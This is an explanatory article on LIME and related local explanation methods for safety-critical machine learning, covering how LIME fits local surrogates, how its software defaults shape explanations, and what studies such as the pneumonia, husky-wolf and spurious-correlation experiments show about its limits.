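# LIME and other local explanation techniques in safety-critical AI: what they reveal, their limits and their cost to performance

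## What is an explanation technique, and why is one wanted in safety-critical AI?

An explanation technique is a procedure that gives a person an account of why a machine-learning model produced a particular output, or of how the model behaves in general. Demand for such accounts is strongest for safety-critical systems, whose failure can kill, injure or cause serious damage. Examples include tools that advise hospitals on which patients to admit and software that detects pedestrians for automated cars. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), is among the most widely used techniques. It explains a single prediction by fitting a small, readable model to the large model's behaviour around that case.

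### How a model can score well and still be dangerous

A trained model is a function a computer has fitted to past examples. It takes in features, the recorded facts about a case, and returns an output. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) uses the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients. Each record has 46 features, including age, heart rate, blood test results and any history of asthma, and the output is a probability of death. A hospital could use that number to admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home.

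Developers fit the model on one part of the records (9,847 patients here) and score it on the rest (4,352 patients), called the test set. The simplest score is test accuracy, the share of test cases the model gets right. Medical work often uses the AUC instead, which is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above a randomly chosen patient who survived. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

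In the mid-1990s an earlier project trained several kinds of model on pneumonia records. On one dataset a neural network reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler method that adds up weighted features. The researchers still judged the network too risky to try on patients, because a more readable model had learned a rule from similar data that patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

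Asthmatic patients with pneumonia did die less often than others, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the care worked so well. Testing could not expose the problem, because the test patients had received the same care and the rule predicted their survival correctly. The harm would begin only when a hospital acted on the output and sent asthmatic patients home without the treatment that had made the prediction correct.

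Greater accuracy does not correct this fault. In *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) used pneumonia records from 1989 to estimate the effect of each risk factor after adjusting for the other recorded factors. A history of asthma lowered the modelled odds of death by 20%, chronic lung disease by 18% and a history of chest pain by more than 30%, and the choice of model made little difference. They found a similar reversal in three decades of intensive-care records from one hospital. Patients with a severely high blood sodium level, above 155 mEq/L, died less often than patients at 145, apparently because doctors treated the severe cases more aggressively. A model that fits those records accurately has almost certainly learned the reversal.

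A good score can also mislead in other ways. Information that will be missing or meaningless when the model is used can leak into the records. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a dataset in which the patient's ID number correlated heavily with the diagnosis. Many different functions can also fit the same data, so even 100% accuracy on a dataset does not ensure that a model has learned the process that produced the labels (*AttributionLab*, 2023).

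*Artificial intelligence explainability* (McDermid, Jia and colleagues, 2021) compares two neural networks that predict whether an intensive-care patient will be ready to come off a ventilator within the next hour. The networks performed almost equally well, scoring 86.5% and 87.1%. DeepLIFT, a technique that traces a network's output back to its inputs, gave age and gender almost no importance in the first network and noticeably more in the second. The first network also relied more on things a clinician would look at, such as the depth of the patient's breaths. McDermid and colleagues warn against concluding that the first network is less biased, since a model can appear to ignore gender and still treat men and women differently. Their comparison also assumes that DeepLIFT describes both networks accurately, and much of the dispute over explanation techniques is about whether that kind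 of assumption is justified.

### Readable models and explanations added afterwards

The 1990s neural network is a black-box model, meaning that people can observe its outputs but cannot follow its workings. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives two reasons a model can be opaque. Some functions are too complicated for anyone to understand, and others are secret because a company owns them.

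An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow directly. Short rule lists qualify, and so does the model that Caruana and colleagues built for the pneumonia data, which has the form

$$g(E[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i \neq j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j).$$

Here $g$ converts the expected outcome to a scale on which contributions add up, each $f_j$ is a curve for one feature, and each $f_{ij}$ is a heat map for a pair of features. The pneumonia model has 56 such terms, and a doctor can look at every one. The graph of the asthma term shows the risk going in the wrong direction, and an expert can delete the term or redraw its graph.

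A post-hoc explanation is computed for an existing model and leaves its predictions unchanged. For the neural network, it might list the features that raised or lowered one patient's predicted risk. Such a list could expose the asthma rule, but repairing it would take a separate step, such as retraining the network without the asthma feature. The 1990s researchers knew of such repairs, but they declined to use the network because they could not tell what else needed repairing. For example, pregnant women might also have received extra care, leading the network to learn that pregnancy is protective.

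Rudin objects to the whole post-hoc approach. An explanation that matched the black box perfectly would be a readable replacement for it, so every post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere. An explanation can also match a model's outputs but use different features to produce them. Rudin's example is a model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history. Because both correlate with race in the data, a second model could reproduce most of the predictions using race, and the resulting "explanation" would name a feature that the first model doesn't use. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that complete faithfulness is usually out of reach, and require only that the explanation match the model for inputs close to the case at hand. This partly answers the first objection but not the second, because correlated features can substitute for each other among those inputs too.

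"Local" in LIME's name refers to this restriction to a neighbourhood. A local explanation covers one prediction, while a global explanation covers the whole model. In *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026) sort the common methods by the question a clinician might ask. They match LIME to the question "why did this specific patient receive this prediction?", whereas other methods show how changing one variable moves the predicted risk across patients. The difference matters for faults like the asthma rule, because a local explanation that lists the five strongest features for one elderly patient may leave out asthma, and the next twenty explanations may leave it out too.

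The remaining vocabulary is easiest to learn from examples. Those below refer to the pneumonia model, and their numbers are invented.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Local surrogate | A simple model fitted to imitate a black-box model near one input | A weighted sum of five features that tracks the network's risk scores for patients much like one 70-year-old |
| Perturbation | An altered copy of the input, given to the model to see how its output changes | The same patient's record with the asthma entry switched off |
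| Interpretable representation | The human-readable parts an explanation refers to | "Age over 65" for a patient record; patches of the picture for a chest X-ray |
| Kernel width | The setting that fixes how fast a perturbation loses weight with distance from the explained input | At a small width, a record that differs in ten features counts for almost nothing |
| Feature attribution | A number for each input feature that states its contribution to a prediction | Age +0.04, asthma −0.02 |
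| Fidelity | How closely the surrogate's outputs match the model's over a stated set of inputs | The surrogate comes within 0.01 of the network on 95 of 100 perturbed records |
| Stability | How little an explanation changes when it is recomputed or when the input barely changes | Asthma stays among the top three features in ten runs out of ten |
| Safety case | A structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use | An argument that the admission tool is safe for adults at one hospital, with test results and clinical review behind it |

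Authors use terms differently, and some call "interpretability" what others call "explainability". Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, treat attribution as one narrow kind of explanation, alongside rules, examples and counterfactuals (cases altered just enough to change the output). *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) points out that a list of attributions does not by itself let a reader work out what the model would output for a given input. Each attribution method must also first define what a feature's absence means, or which inputs count as nearby, and Sarpong and Commey argue that an attribution has meaning only relative to those choices.

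### Who wants an explanation, and for what

In the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning (March 2024), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) names four groups that need explanations: those who develop a system, those who approve it, those who work with it, and those who analyse afterwards what it did. A proposed third issue, which EASA (2026) released for comment in June, extends the guidance to more automated operations, where the human user may be remote or absent. The four groups' needs differ so much that a technique can serve one group well and another badly.

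Developers use explanations as starting points for finding faults. EASA's list for this group includes finding the limits of the model, bias in the data, and regions of the input space where performance is poor. If an explanation points to asthma, the developer can pull the records, retrain the model and test it. A misleading explanation wastes an afternoon. Missing a fault is more serious, so developers need techniques that reveal rules nobody thought to look for.

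The assessor who approves a system has to judge in advance every case it will meet under its stated conditions of use. McDermid and colleagues therefore assign the regulator global explanations of the data and the model, and mark explanations of single predictions as not applicable to system approval. Ribeiro and colleagues similarly distinguish trusting a prediction from trusting a model. For trust in a model, they propose showing the user a small, varied selection of explained predictions. To weigh these explanations as evidence in a safety case, an assessor would need to know how much of the model's behaviour the selection covers and how often the explanations are wrong.

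An operator, such as a doctor, pilot or air traffic controller, must decide whether to act on a single output, so the explanation has to arrive in time and in familiar terms. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model predicts flu, and the doctor sees that sneezing and headache counted for the prediction and the absence of fatigue counted against it. EASA lists building the user's trust among the purposes of explanation at this stage. EASA (2026) also warns, in a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, that operators may trust a system too much as well as too little. Explanations should therefore help operators tell good outputs from bad ones, not only build trust. Giving that help may be unrealistic in some settings. McDermid and colleagues doubt that real-time explanations would be useful to people in automated cars.

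An investigator works after the event, when time is less pressing, and has to explain one output, on one recorded input, from the version of the model that was running that day. Local explanations suit this task, and McDermid and colleagues suggest LIME as one candidate. But the investigator must also recommend how to prevent the next accident, which requires a global view of the model and its training data. Two investigators who run the same technique on the same record should get the same answer, or the finding will not hold up in court. The model gives a feature weight because doing so worked on the training data, which people chose, so a list of influential features can only be part of the finding.

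### True of the model, true of the world

Suppose a technique explains the 1990s neural network flawlessly. For a patient with asthma, the explanation lists asthma as a factor that lowers the predicted risk. This correctly describes the network, but asthma does not actually lower the risk from pneumonia, and a doctor who believed it did could send home a patient who then dies. A faithful explanation of a wrong model describes the model's error. Rudin notes that "explanation" in this field refers to how a model works, as opposed to how the world works.

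The two aims can conflict, as Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) show in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* using Shapley values. These come from game theory and divide a total among players according to what each adds, averaged over every order in which they could join. Treating a model's features as players requires deciding what the model would output if only some features were known. The interventional approach fills in the unknown features without regard to the known ones, while the observational approach fills them in based on what the known ones imply.

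In their toy model $f(x) = x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3$, every feature averages zero. For the input $(1, 1, 1)$, the interventional attributions are 1, 2 and 3, which are the model's coefficients. If $x_2$ and $x_3$ have correlation $\rho$, the interventional values do not change, but the observational ones become 1, $2 + \rho/2$ and $3 - \rho/2$. As $\rho$ approaches 1, the observational values for the second and third features both approach 2.5, although the model is the same. The observational version can also give an attribution to a feature that the model does not use. When Chen and colleagues trained a model of five-year mortality without body mass index, the index still received an attribution because it correlates with features the model does use.

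Which version is better depends on the purpose, and they tested both versions on two tasks. For a model of loan defaults, they ranked each applicant's features by attribution and reset the top ones to the average. Using the interventional ranking lowered the predicted risk of default far more, as expected, because it picks out the features the model uses. They then simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40, because it also gave weight to informative genes that the fitted model had dropped.

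The gene experiment is an easier case than hospital records, however, because Chen and colleagues built the response from the 40 genes themselves, with no hidden treatment in between. In the pneumonia records, asthma really is linked to survival, so an explanation that is true to the data repeats that link, just as one that is true to the model does. The word "interventional" is also misleading here, because the intervention is only on the entries in a record. Switching off the asthma entry shows what the model would then output, not what would happen to a patient. Sarpong and Commey argue that attributions become causal only under assumptions about how the data came about, which studies rarely state and the data satisfy even more rarely.

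Someone therefore has to interpret the explanation using outside knowledge. This was easy with asthma, because the rule contradicted what every doctor knows. Other parts of the pneumonia model of Caruana and colleagues are less clear, such as the lower risk of death it predicts for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspect the same cause, earlier and more aggressive care. They could see exactly how the model worked but could not confirm this from its graphs, and they leave the question to further investigation.

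## How does LIME explain a single prediction?

LIME needs only a model's outputs. It fits a small model to them, usually a weighted sum, and the weights are the explanation. The running example here is a hypothetical hospital alarm model that scores patients between 0 and 1. One patient scores 0.8 and has three abnormal findings: high lactate (a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen), low blood pressure and fever.

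### The objective

Ribeiro and colleagues define the explanation of an input $x$ as

$$\xi(x) = \operatorname*{argmin}_{g \in G} \;\bigl[\, \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g) \,\bigr].$$

Here $f$ is the black-box model. For a classifier, its output is the probability of one class, and each class gets its own explanation. $G$ is a family of simple models, such as weighted sums or small decision trees, and each $g$ in $G$ is a candidate for the local surrogate. "Argmin" picks the $g$ that minimizes the expression after it, which is the sum of two penalties. $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly $g$ imitates $f$ near $x$, and $\Omega$ measures how complicated $g$ is, for example by the depth of a tree or the number of non-zero weights. The function $\pi_x$ defines "near" by weighting each perturbation according to its closeness to $x$.

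The black box takes $x$ itself, which may be a row of measurements or a grid of pixels, while the surrogate takes the interpretable representation $x'$, a list of ones and zeros that records which human-readable parts are present. The alarm patient has all three findings, so $x' = (1, 1, 1)$. Every perturbation also has two forms. For the patient without the high lactate, $z' = (0, 1, 1)$, and $z$ is a full record with some other lactate value filled in so that the alarm model can score it.

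Ribeiro and colleagues then settle on weighted sums, $g(z') = w_g \cdot z'$, with one weight for each part. They measure the mismatch by

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \pi_x(z_i)\,\bigl(f(z_i) - g(z_i')\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x, z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

The sum runs over $N$ perturbations, where $z_i$ and $z_i'$ are the two forms of perturbation $i$. $D$ is a distance between inputs and $\sigma$ is the kernel width. A perturbation's weight is 1 at distance zero, 0.37 at distance $\sigma$ and 0.02 at $2\sigma$, so errors on distant perturbations hardly count. LIME sets the penalty $\Omega$ to zero if $g$ has at most $K$ non-zero weights and to infinity otherwise, which makes $K$ a hard limit.

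### The steps in order

1. Build the interpretable representation by dividing the input into parts a person can recognise.
2. Draw $N$ perturbations. In the 2016 version, LIME first picks at random how many parts to keep, and then which ones.
3. Query the model. LIME turns each $z'$ back into a complete input $z$ and records $f(z)$. (With a large model this is the slow step.)
4. Weight each perturbation by its distance from the original, using the kernel above.
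5. Select $K$ parts. Finding the best $K$ by trying every combination would take too long, so Ribeiro and colleagues use the lasso, a form of regression whose penalty pushes many weights to exactly zero. They relax the penalty until $K$ parts have non-zero weights.
6. Fit the weighted sum again by least squares, using only those $K$ parts.
7. Read off the weights. A weight of 0.3 on high lactate means that the surrogate's output falls by 0.3 when that finding is absent. A negative weight counts against the prediction.

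By January 2025, more than 21,000 papers had cited LIME, according to *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025), a survey of its variants. The survey divides the procedure into four stages (making the parts, making the perturbations, fitting the surrogate and presenting the result) and sorts the variants by the stages they change. The objective leaves choices open at all four stages, and the first two depend most on the kind of data.

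### Words, patches and quartiles

For text, the parts are the words in the document, and LIME perturbs the document by deleting some of them. From "the scan shows no fracture" it might produce "the scan shows fracture" or "scan no". The standard software deletes every occurrence of a word together, so each word gets one weight however often it appears. Users can switch to separate weights for each position if the model takes account of word order. The surrogate's only input is which words remain, so the explanation is readable even if the model itself converts words into long lists of numbers.

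For images, a segmentation algorithm first divides the picture into patches of similar neighbouring pixels, called superpixels. Ribeiro and colleagues grey out the patches that a perturbation removes, while the current software fills each removed patch with its own average colour unless the user chooses another colour. Using patches limits what an explanation can express. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The tone is in every patch, so no list of present and absent patches can describe the rule.

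Tables need a different approach, because a model that takes lactate as an input cannot run without a lactate value. *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes the usual solution. LIME splits each numerical column at its quartiles, giving four bins that each hold a quarter of the training records. For each perturbation, it draws a bin for every column, then draws a value inside that bin from a bell curve cut off at the bin's edges. The model scores the resulting record, but the surrogate receives only a 1 for each column that landed in the patient's own bin and a 0 for each of the others. For a categorical column, such as blood group, LIME draws a value according to its frequency in the training data and records whether it matches the patient's.

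A line in a LIME explanation might read "lactate > 2.4: +0.3". That weight compares the top bin with a mixture of the other three, and the surrogate gives a lactate of 2.5 the same weight as one of 9. LIME also samples each column independently, so a perturbation can combine a very low systolic blood pressure with a very high diastolic one. The model's prediction for that impossible patient is still used to fit the surrogate.

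### What the software does by default

Most users take these choices from the Python package that Ribeiro maintains. The newest version on piwheels' *lime* page, part of a repository of Python software, is 0.2.0.1, from June 2020. The developers' reference manual, *lime package*, gives these defaults:

| Input | Perturbations | Distance | Kernel width | Parts in the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
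| Table | 5,000 | Euclidean | 0.75 × √(number of columns) | 10 |
| Text | 5,000 | Cosine | 25 | 10 |
| Image | 1,000 | Cosine | 0.25 | All patches, of which the display shows up to 5 that favour the class |

With these defaults, the package measures distance between the lists of ones and zeros. The widths for text and images look very different but are equivalent, because the text code multiplies its distances by 100. The code uses the square root of the 2016 paper's kernel, so the weights fall more slowly with distance.

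The fitting has also changed, and the lasso is now only an option. If the user asks for six parts or fewer, the package adds them one at a time, choosing whichever most improves the fit each time. For longer explanations, it fits all the parts together and keeps those with the largest weights. The final fit, in *def explain_instance_with_data()*, uses ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. The penalty has strength 1, which makes little difference with thousands of perturbations. The fit also includes an intercept, a constant added to the weighted sum.

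These defaults are less local than the method's name suggests. For a table, the kernel formula gives a weight of 0.41 to a perturbation that falls outside the patient's bin in every column. A typical perturbation changes about three quarters of the numerical columns and gets a weight of 0.51. For images, the package switches each patch on or off with equal probability, so the surrogate is fitted mainly to pictures with about half their patches missing. If a picture has 60 patches, a typical perturbation lacks about 30, and even the closest of 1,000 perturbations will usually lack more than a dozen.

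Reducing the width is not a simple remedy. Garreau and von Luxburg point out that with a very large width, the surrogate must approximate the model everywhere, which fails if the model is complicated. With a very small width, only perturbations in the same bin as the patient in every column keep any weight. LIME encodes all of these as identical lists of ones, so the surrogate has no variation to fit and becomes a constant.

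Other versions of LIME use different settings. The R version from tidymodels, a family of statistical packages, also draws 5,000 perturbations but measures distance with Gower's formula, which can mix numbers and categories. Xplique, a Python library for explaining neural networks, draws 150, with a kernel width of 45 and a ridge penalty of 2. Knowing only that a study used LIME is therefore not enough to reproduce its explanations.

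### One alarm, several explanations

The effect of the settings is easiest to see in a model small enough to check by hand. Let $L$, $P$ and $F$ be 1 if high lactate, low pressure and fever are present, and 0 if they are absent. Suppose the alarm model is

$$f = 0.1 + 0.6\,LP + 0.1\,F.$$

The product $LP$ equals 1 only if both findings are present, so high lactate adds nothing without low pressure, and vice versa. The patient has all three findings and scores $0.1 + 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.8$.

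Three findings allow eight on/off combinations, few enough to use them all. Fitting a weighted sum to the eight with equal weight gives

$$g_{\text{wide}} = -0.05 + 0.3\,L + 0.3\,P + 0.1\,F.$$

This surrogate predicts 0.65 for the patient, while the model predicts 0.8. The surrogate is off by 0.15 on all eight combinations because no weighted sum can reproduce the "both together" rule.

Now put all the weight on the patient and the three neighbours that differ in one finding. The model scores the patient 0.8. It gives 0.2 without the lactate, 0.2 without the low pressure and 0.7 without the fever. An intercept and three weights can match four scores exactly:

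$$g_{\text{near}} = -0.5 + 0.6\,L + 0.6\,P + 0.1\,F.$$

The surrogate now matches the model exactly for this patient. But if lactate and pressure are both normal and only the fever remains, it predicts −0.4, which is not a possible score, while the model gives 0.2.

Intermediate kernel widths give intermediate results. If the squared distance is the number of changed findings, and $r$ is the weight of a perturbation with one change, then lactate and pressure each get a coefficient of $0.6/(1+r)$. The table uses the kernel from the 2016 paper and leaves out the ridge penalty.

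| Weighting of the eight combinations | Lactate and pressure, each | Fever | Surrogate for the patient (model: 0.8) | Surrogate for fever alone (model: 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| $\sigma = 1$ | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.76 | −0.12 |
| $\sigma = 0.5$ | 0.59 | 0.10 | 0.80 | −0.38 |
| Only the patient and the one-change neighbours | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.80 | −0.40 |

Which explanation is better depends on how someone uses it. Suppose the alarm sounds above 0.4, and a nurse wants to know whether it would stop if the lactate alone returned to normal. It would, because the model's score would drop from 0.8 to 0.2. Subtracting the near surrogate's weight of 0.6 from 0.8 gives this score, but subtracting the wide surrogate's weight of 0.3 gives 0.5, which would keep the alarm on. If lactate and pressure both returned to normal, the score would again be 0.2, which the wide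 weights predict correctly ($0.8 - 0.3 - 0.3$) and the near ones do not. Neither list shows that the two findings matter only in combination. The wide weights also equal the Shapley values for this case, which Kernel SHAP, a related method, estimates by fitting a similar sum with different weighting.

The package scores each explanation with $R^2$, the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the surrogate reproduces. The near surrogate gets 1 on its four combinations, and the wide one gets 0.68 on its eight. These scores are not comparable, because each applies only to the perturbations and weights used in that fit. The near surrogate does worse than a constant guess of 0.3 when all eight combinations are weighted equally.

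The choice of perturbations can matter even more than the kernel. The fitted weight for low pressure is 0.6 times the kernel-weighted share of perturbations with high lactate. Suppose high lactate and low pressure each occur in 10% of the training records. The package draws yes/no findings at their training frequencies, so most perturbations have neither. With the default kernel width for three columns, perturbations with high lactate make up only 13% of the total kernel weight, so low pressure gets a fitted weight of about 0.08. High lactate gets the same by symmetry, and fever keeps its 0.10.

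The default explanation would therefore rank fever first for this patient, even though removing the fever would lower the model's score only to 0.7 and removing either of the other findings would lower it to 0.2. The surrogate predicts 0.35 for this patient, while the model's score is 0.8, and that gap should warn anyone who looks at it. The package returns the surrogate's prediction, but its standard bar chart of the weights leaves it out.

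With the same alarm model, patient and fitting method, changing the kernel width and the source of the perturbations raised the weight on lactate from 0.08 to 0.6 and altered which finding came first. A LIME explanation depends on these settings as well as on the model, so a safety record that includes the explanation should also include the settings.

### Choosing a few explanations to represent a model

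Ribeiro and colleagues have the user judge a whole model by reading a small, varied selection of explanations. The user sets a budget $B$, the number of explanations they are willing to read, and a procedure called submodular pick chooses the selection.

The procedure first explains $n$ cases and arranges the results in a matrix $\mathcal{W}$, with a row for each case and a column for each part. The entry $\mathcal{W}_{ij}$ is the size of part $j$'s weight in the explanation of case $i$, ignoring its sign. Each part then gets an overall importance, $I_j = \sqrt{\sum_i \mathcal{W}_{ij}}$, which is higher for parts that matter in many cases. The value of a set $V$ of explanations is its coverage,

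$$c(V, \mathcal{W}, I) = \sum_{j} \mathbb{1}[\exists i \in V : \mathcal{W}_{ij} > 0]\; I_j.$$

The bracketed term is 1 if part $j$ appears in at least one chosen explanation and 0 otherwise. Coverage is thus the total importance of the parts the user will see, with each part counted once.

Suppose LIME has explained four alarms and the budget is two explanations. The first explanation includes lactate and pressure, the second includes lactate, pressure and fever, the third includes lactate and fever, and the fourth includes heart rate and age. Let every included part have weight 1. Lactate appears three times, so its importance is $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$. Pressure and fever get 1.41 each, and heart rate and age get 1 each. The second explanation has the highest coverage, 4.56, so the procedure picks it first. The first and third would then add nothing new, so it picks the fourth.

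Finding the best set of explanations is computationally hard, but repeatedly adding the one that contributes most coverage is quick. Because the coverage an explanation adds never increases as the set grows, a property called submodularity, this method is guaranteed to reach at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best achievable coverage. By default, the package explains 1,000 randomly chosen cases, with up to ten parts each, and returns five of the explanations.

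The guarantee applies only to the parts that appear in the explanations, not to the model's behaviour. A rule such as the asthma one stays hidden if no sampled explanation includes it. If one does, the procedure has some advantage over random choice in finding it, because an explanation with a new part adds coverage and another explanation about lactate does not. But a part that rarely appears has low importance, so the budget of five explanations may be used up before it is shown. Coverage also doesn't account for the direction of an effect. After the user has seen a case where fever raises the score, a case where fever lowers it adds no coverage for fever, even though a reviewer may need to see that contrast.

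Images pose a further problem because patch 12 in one photograph does not correspond to patch 12 in another. The columns of the matrix would have to represent features that photographs share, such as colour or texture, and Ribeiro and colleagues leave that to future work.

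## What have LIME explanations revealed about models?

The best-known results come from the 2016 paper that introduced LIME. Ribeiro and colleagues knew in advance what was wrong with the models they examined, which made the results easy to score. A safety reviewer usually doesn't know whether a model has a fault, or what the fault is, so later studies that hid the fault from users matter at least as much.

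### Models with a known answer

Ribeiro and colleagues first tested whether LIME identifies the features a model uses. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees to classify book and DVD reviews as positive or negative, with each prediction using at most ten features. With ten words per explanation and 15,000 perturbations, LIME recovered on average more than 90% of the features used for each test review. This held for both types of model and both sets of reviews.

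This score measures recall, so it does not penalise an explanation for also naming words the model ignores. The models were also simple enough to understand without LIME. If a network uses hundreds of features for one prediction, a list of ten cannot include them all.

In another test, they added ten artificial features that correlated with the right answer in the training and validation data but not in the test data. They then trained pairs of models whose validation scores were almost equal but whose test scores differed by at least five percentage points. A simulated user read some explanations, distrusted every artificial feature that appeared in them, and chose between the models on that basis. LIME combined with submodular pick led to the right choice more often than the alternatives, especially when the user saw only a few explanations. But the simulated user could recognise a bad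 feature on sight, which is often hard to do in practice.

### A text classifier that read the headers

Ribeiro and colleagues also used LIME to find a fault that nobody had planted. They trained a classifier on the 20 newsgroups dataset, a collection of posts to internet discussion groups, to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It classified 94.0% of held-out posts correctly, but LIME's explanations listed words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message headers. "Posting" appears in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those are in the atheism class. Removing the headers did not solve the problem, because the classifier then used the names of people who posted often.

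To measure the harm from these features, they collected 819 web pages on each subject and compared the original classifier with one trained after they removed many of the features by hand.

| Classifier | Accuracy on held-out posts | Accuracy on new web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Anyone choosing by the usual test score would pick the worse classifier, which barely beats guessing on the web pages. The researchers then used Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to recruit people who knew something about religion but were not machine-learning experts. They saw explanations from both classifiers side by side, for at most six documents and with six words per explanation, and most picked the cleaned classifier. They did better when submodular pick chose the documents than when the documents were chosen at random.

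LIME was not essential to this result. A cruder method, which deletes the most influential words one by one until the prediction changes, also led most users to the right answer, though less often. No group saw the documents without explanations, so the experiment doesn't show exactly how much the explanations helped. They probably helped a good deal, because in an earlier study that Ribeiro and colleagues cite, people looked at many mistakes on the same data and still missed the problem.

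In a follow-up experiment, users tried to repair the original classifier. Ten users read explanations of its predictions and marked words to delete, and the researchers retrained it once for each user. Five new users then did the same for each of the ten resulting classifiers, and a third round brought the number of classifiers to 250. Accuracy on the web pages rose substantially, although the users did not know those pages existed. Each user spent about 3.6 minutes per round. With submodular pick, users removed about 200 words over the rounds leading to each final classifier, and at least half of the users agreed on 174 of them.

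This is good evidence that LIME can help people find and fix a real fault. But this fault was easy to spot, because "Posting" obviously has nothing to do with religion. In a hospital model, every feature may be medically plausible, and the fault may lie in the size or direction of an effect.

### Wolves, huskies and snow

For the husky experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier. They chose 20 training photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's appearance.

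Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course saw ten predictions from the husky-wolf classifier. Eight were correct, and the two mistakes were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, then answered again after seeing the same photographs with LIME explanations.

| | Before explanations | After explanations |
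|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations made the fault much easier to identify. But 17 students distrusted the classifier before seeing any explanations, and its two mistakes were a strong hint about the fault. No comparison group looked at the photographs a second time without explanations, so some of the change may have come from the second look.

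In *LIMEtree*, Sokol and Flach (2020) re-examined a husky photograph with a standard image network, which gave "Eskimo dog" a probability of 83%. They point out that a patch of snow still looks like snow after LIME's software has filled it with its average colour. When they hid everything except the most important patch, the network still gave "Eskimo dog" 77% with average colours as the fill, but only 9% with black. Changing the fill colour also reversed the order of the two most important patches.

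The original classifier in the 2016 example did depend on snow, and the 2016 team explained it by greying patches out, so critics go too far when they conclude that the role of snow is doubtful. But their criticism does point to a different danger. If hiding the snow leaves something that looks like snow, the model's output hardly changes and LIME gives the snow too little weight, so a reviewer could miss the kind of fault that LIME became famous for revealing.

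Snow also suits LIME because it fills particular patches of an image, unlike the sepia tone that Ribeiro and colleagues give as a counterexample. Medical images can also contain many signals that are spread over the whole picture, such as blur, brightness and the traces left by a particular scanner.

### Faults that users did not know to look for

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They planted three spurious signals, meaning features that predict the answer in the training data but have nothing to do with the task: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. They counted a network as faulty if adding a signal to an image made it switch to the class tied to that signal more than 85% of the time, and as sound if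 this happened less than 10% of the time.

The researchers tested four kinds of heat map based on a network's gradients (how its output responds to tiny changes in each pixel), along with two other types of explanation. They did not test LIME, so the results apply to it only by analogy. On hand X-rays with the tag, heat maps from faulty networks scored 0.65 to 0.81, on a scale from 0 to 1, for similarity to a map highlighting only the tag. Someone who already suspected the tag could therefore confirm it. But maps from sound networks, which ignored the tag, scored 0.46 to 0.61, so a reviewer could easily have concluded that a sound network relied on it. None of the methods reliably exposed the blur.

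Images without the tag are the harder case, because a reviewer who doesn't know about the tag may not think to look at images that have it. Adebayo and colleagues compared maps from faulty and sound networks on untagged images and concluded that the maps would not reveal the fault. But for three of the four methods, the similarity between the maps on hand X-rays was only 0.35 to 0.39, which they class as weak, so the maps did differ. A reviewer without a sound copy of the network for comparison would still have had trouble using the difference.

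They also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, and only some were warned about possible spurious signals. Without a warning, the median rating for a faulty classifier was 4 with no explanation and 3 with any of the three types of explanation tested, so explanations lowered people's confidence but not enough for them to reject the classifier. Among those warned, only one type brought the median down to 2. It measures a network's reliance on a concept the user names, so the user must already suspect something. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), an earlier study from the same group, had a similar result with birds placed on sky backgrounds and dogs in bamboo forest. Users rejected networks with other faults but were uncertain about the one that relied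 on the background.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations often contain the information but people can't see it. They trained 100 faulty and 100 sound networks for each planted signal, using simple images of shapes. They then trained a separate classifier to tell from a single explanation which kind of network had produced the prediction. When tested on heat maps from new networks, the classifier was right 80% of the time for a small square, 83% for a stripe and 72% for noise spread over the whole image, compared with 50% for guessing.

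This result corrects the claim that heat maps contain nothing useful about unknown faults, but it doesn't yet give reviewers a tool. The classifier had learned from 140 networks already labelled faulty or sound with respect to the same signal, and nobody has such a collection for a fault they haven't thought of.

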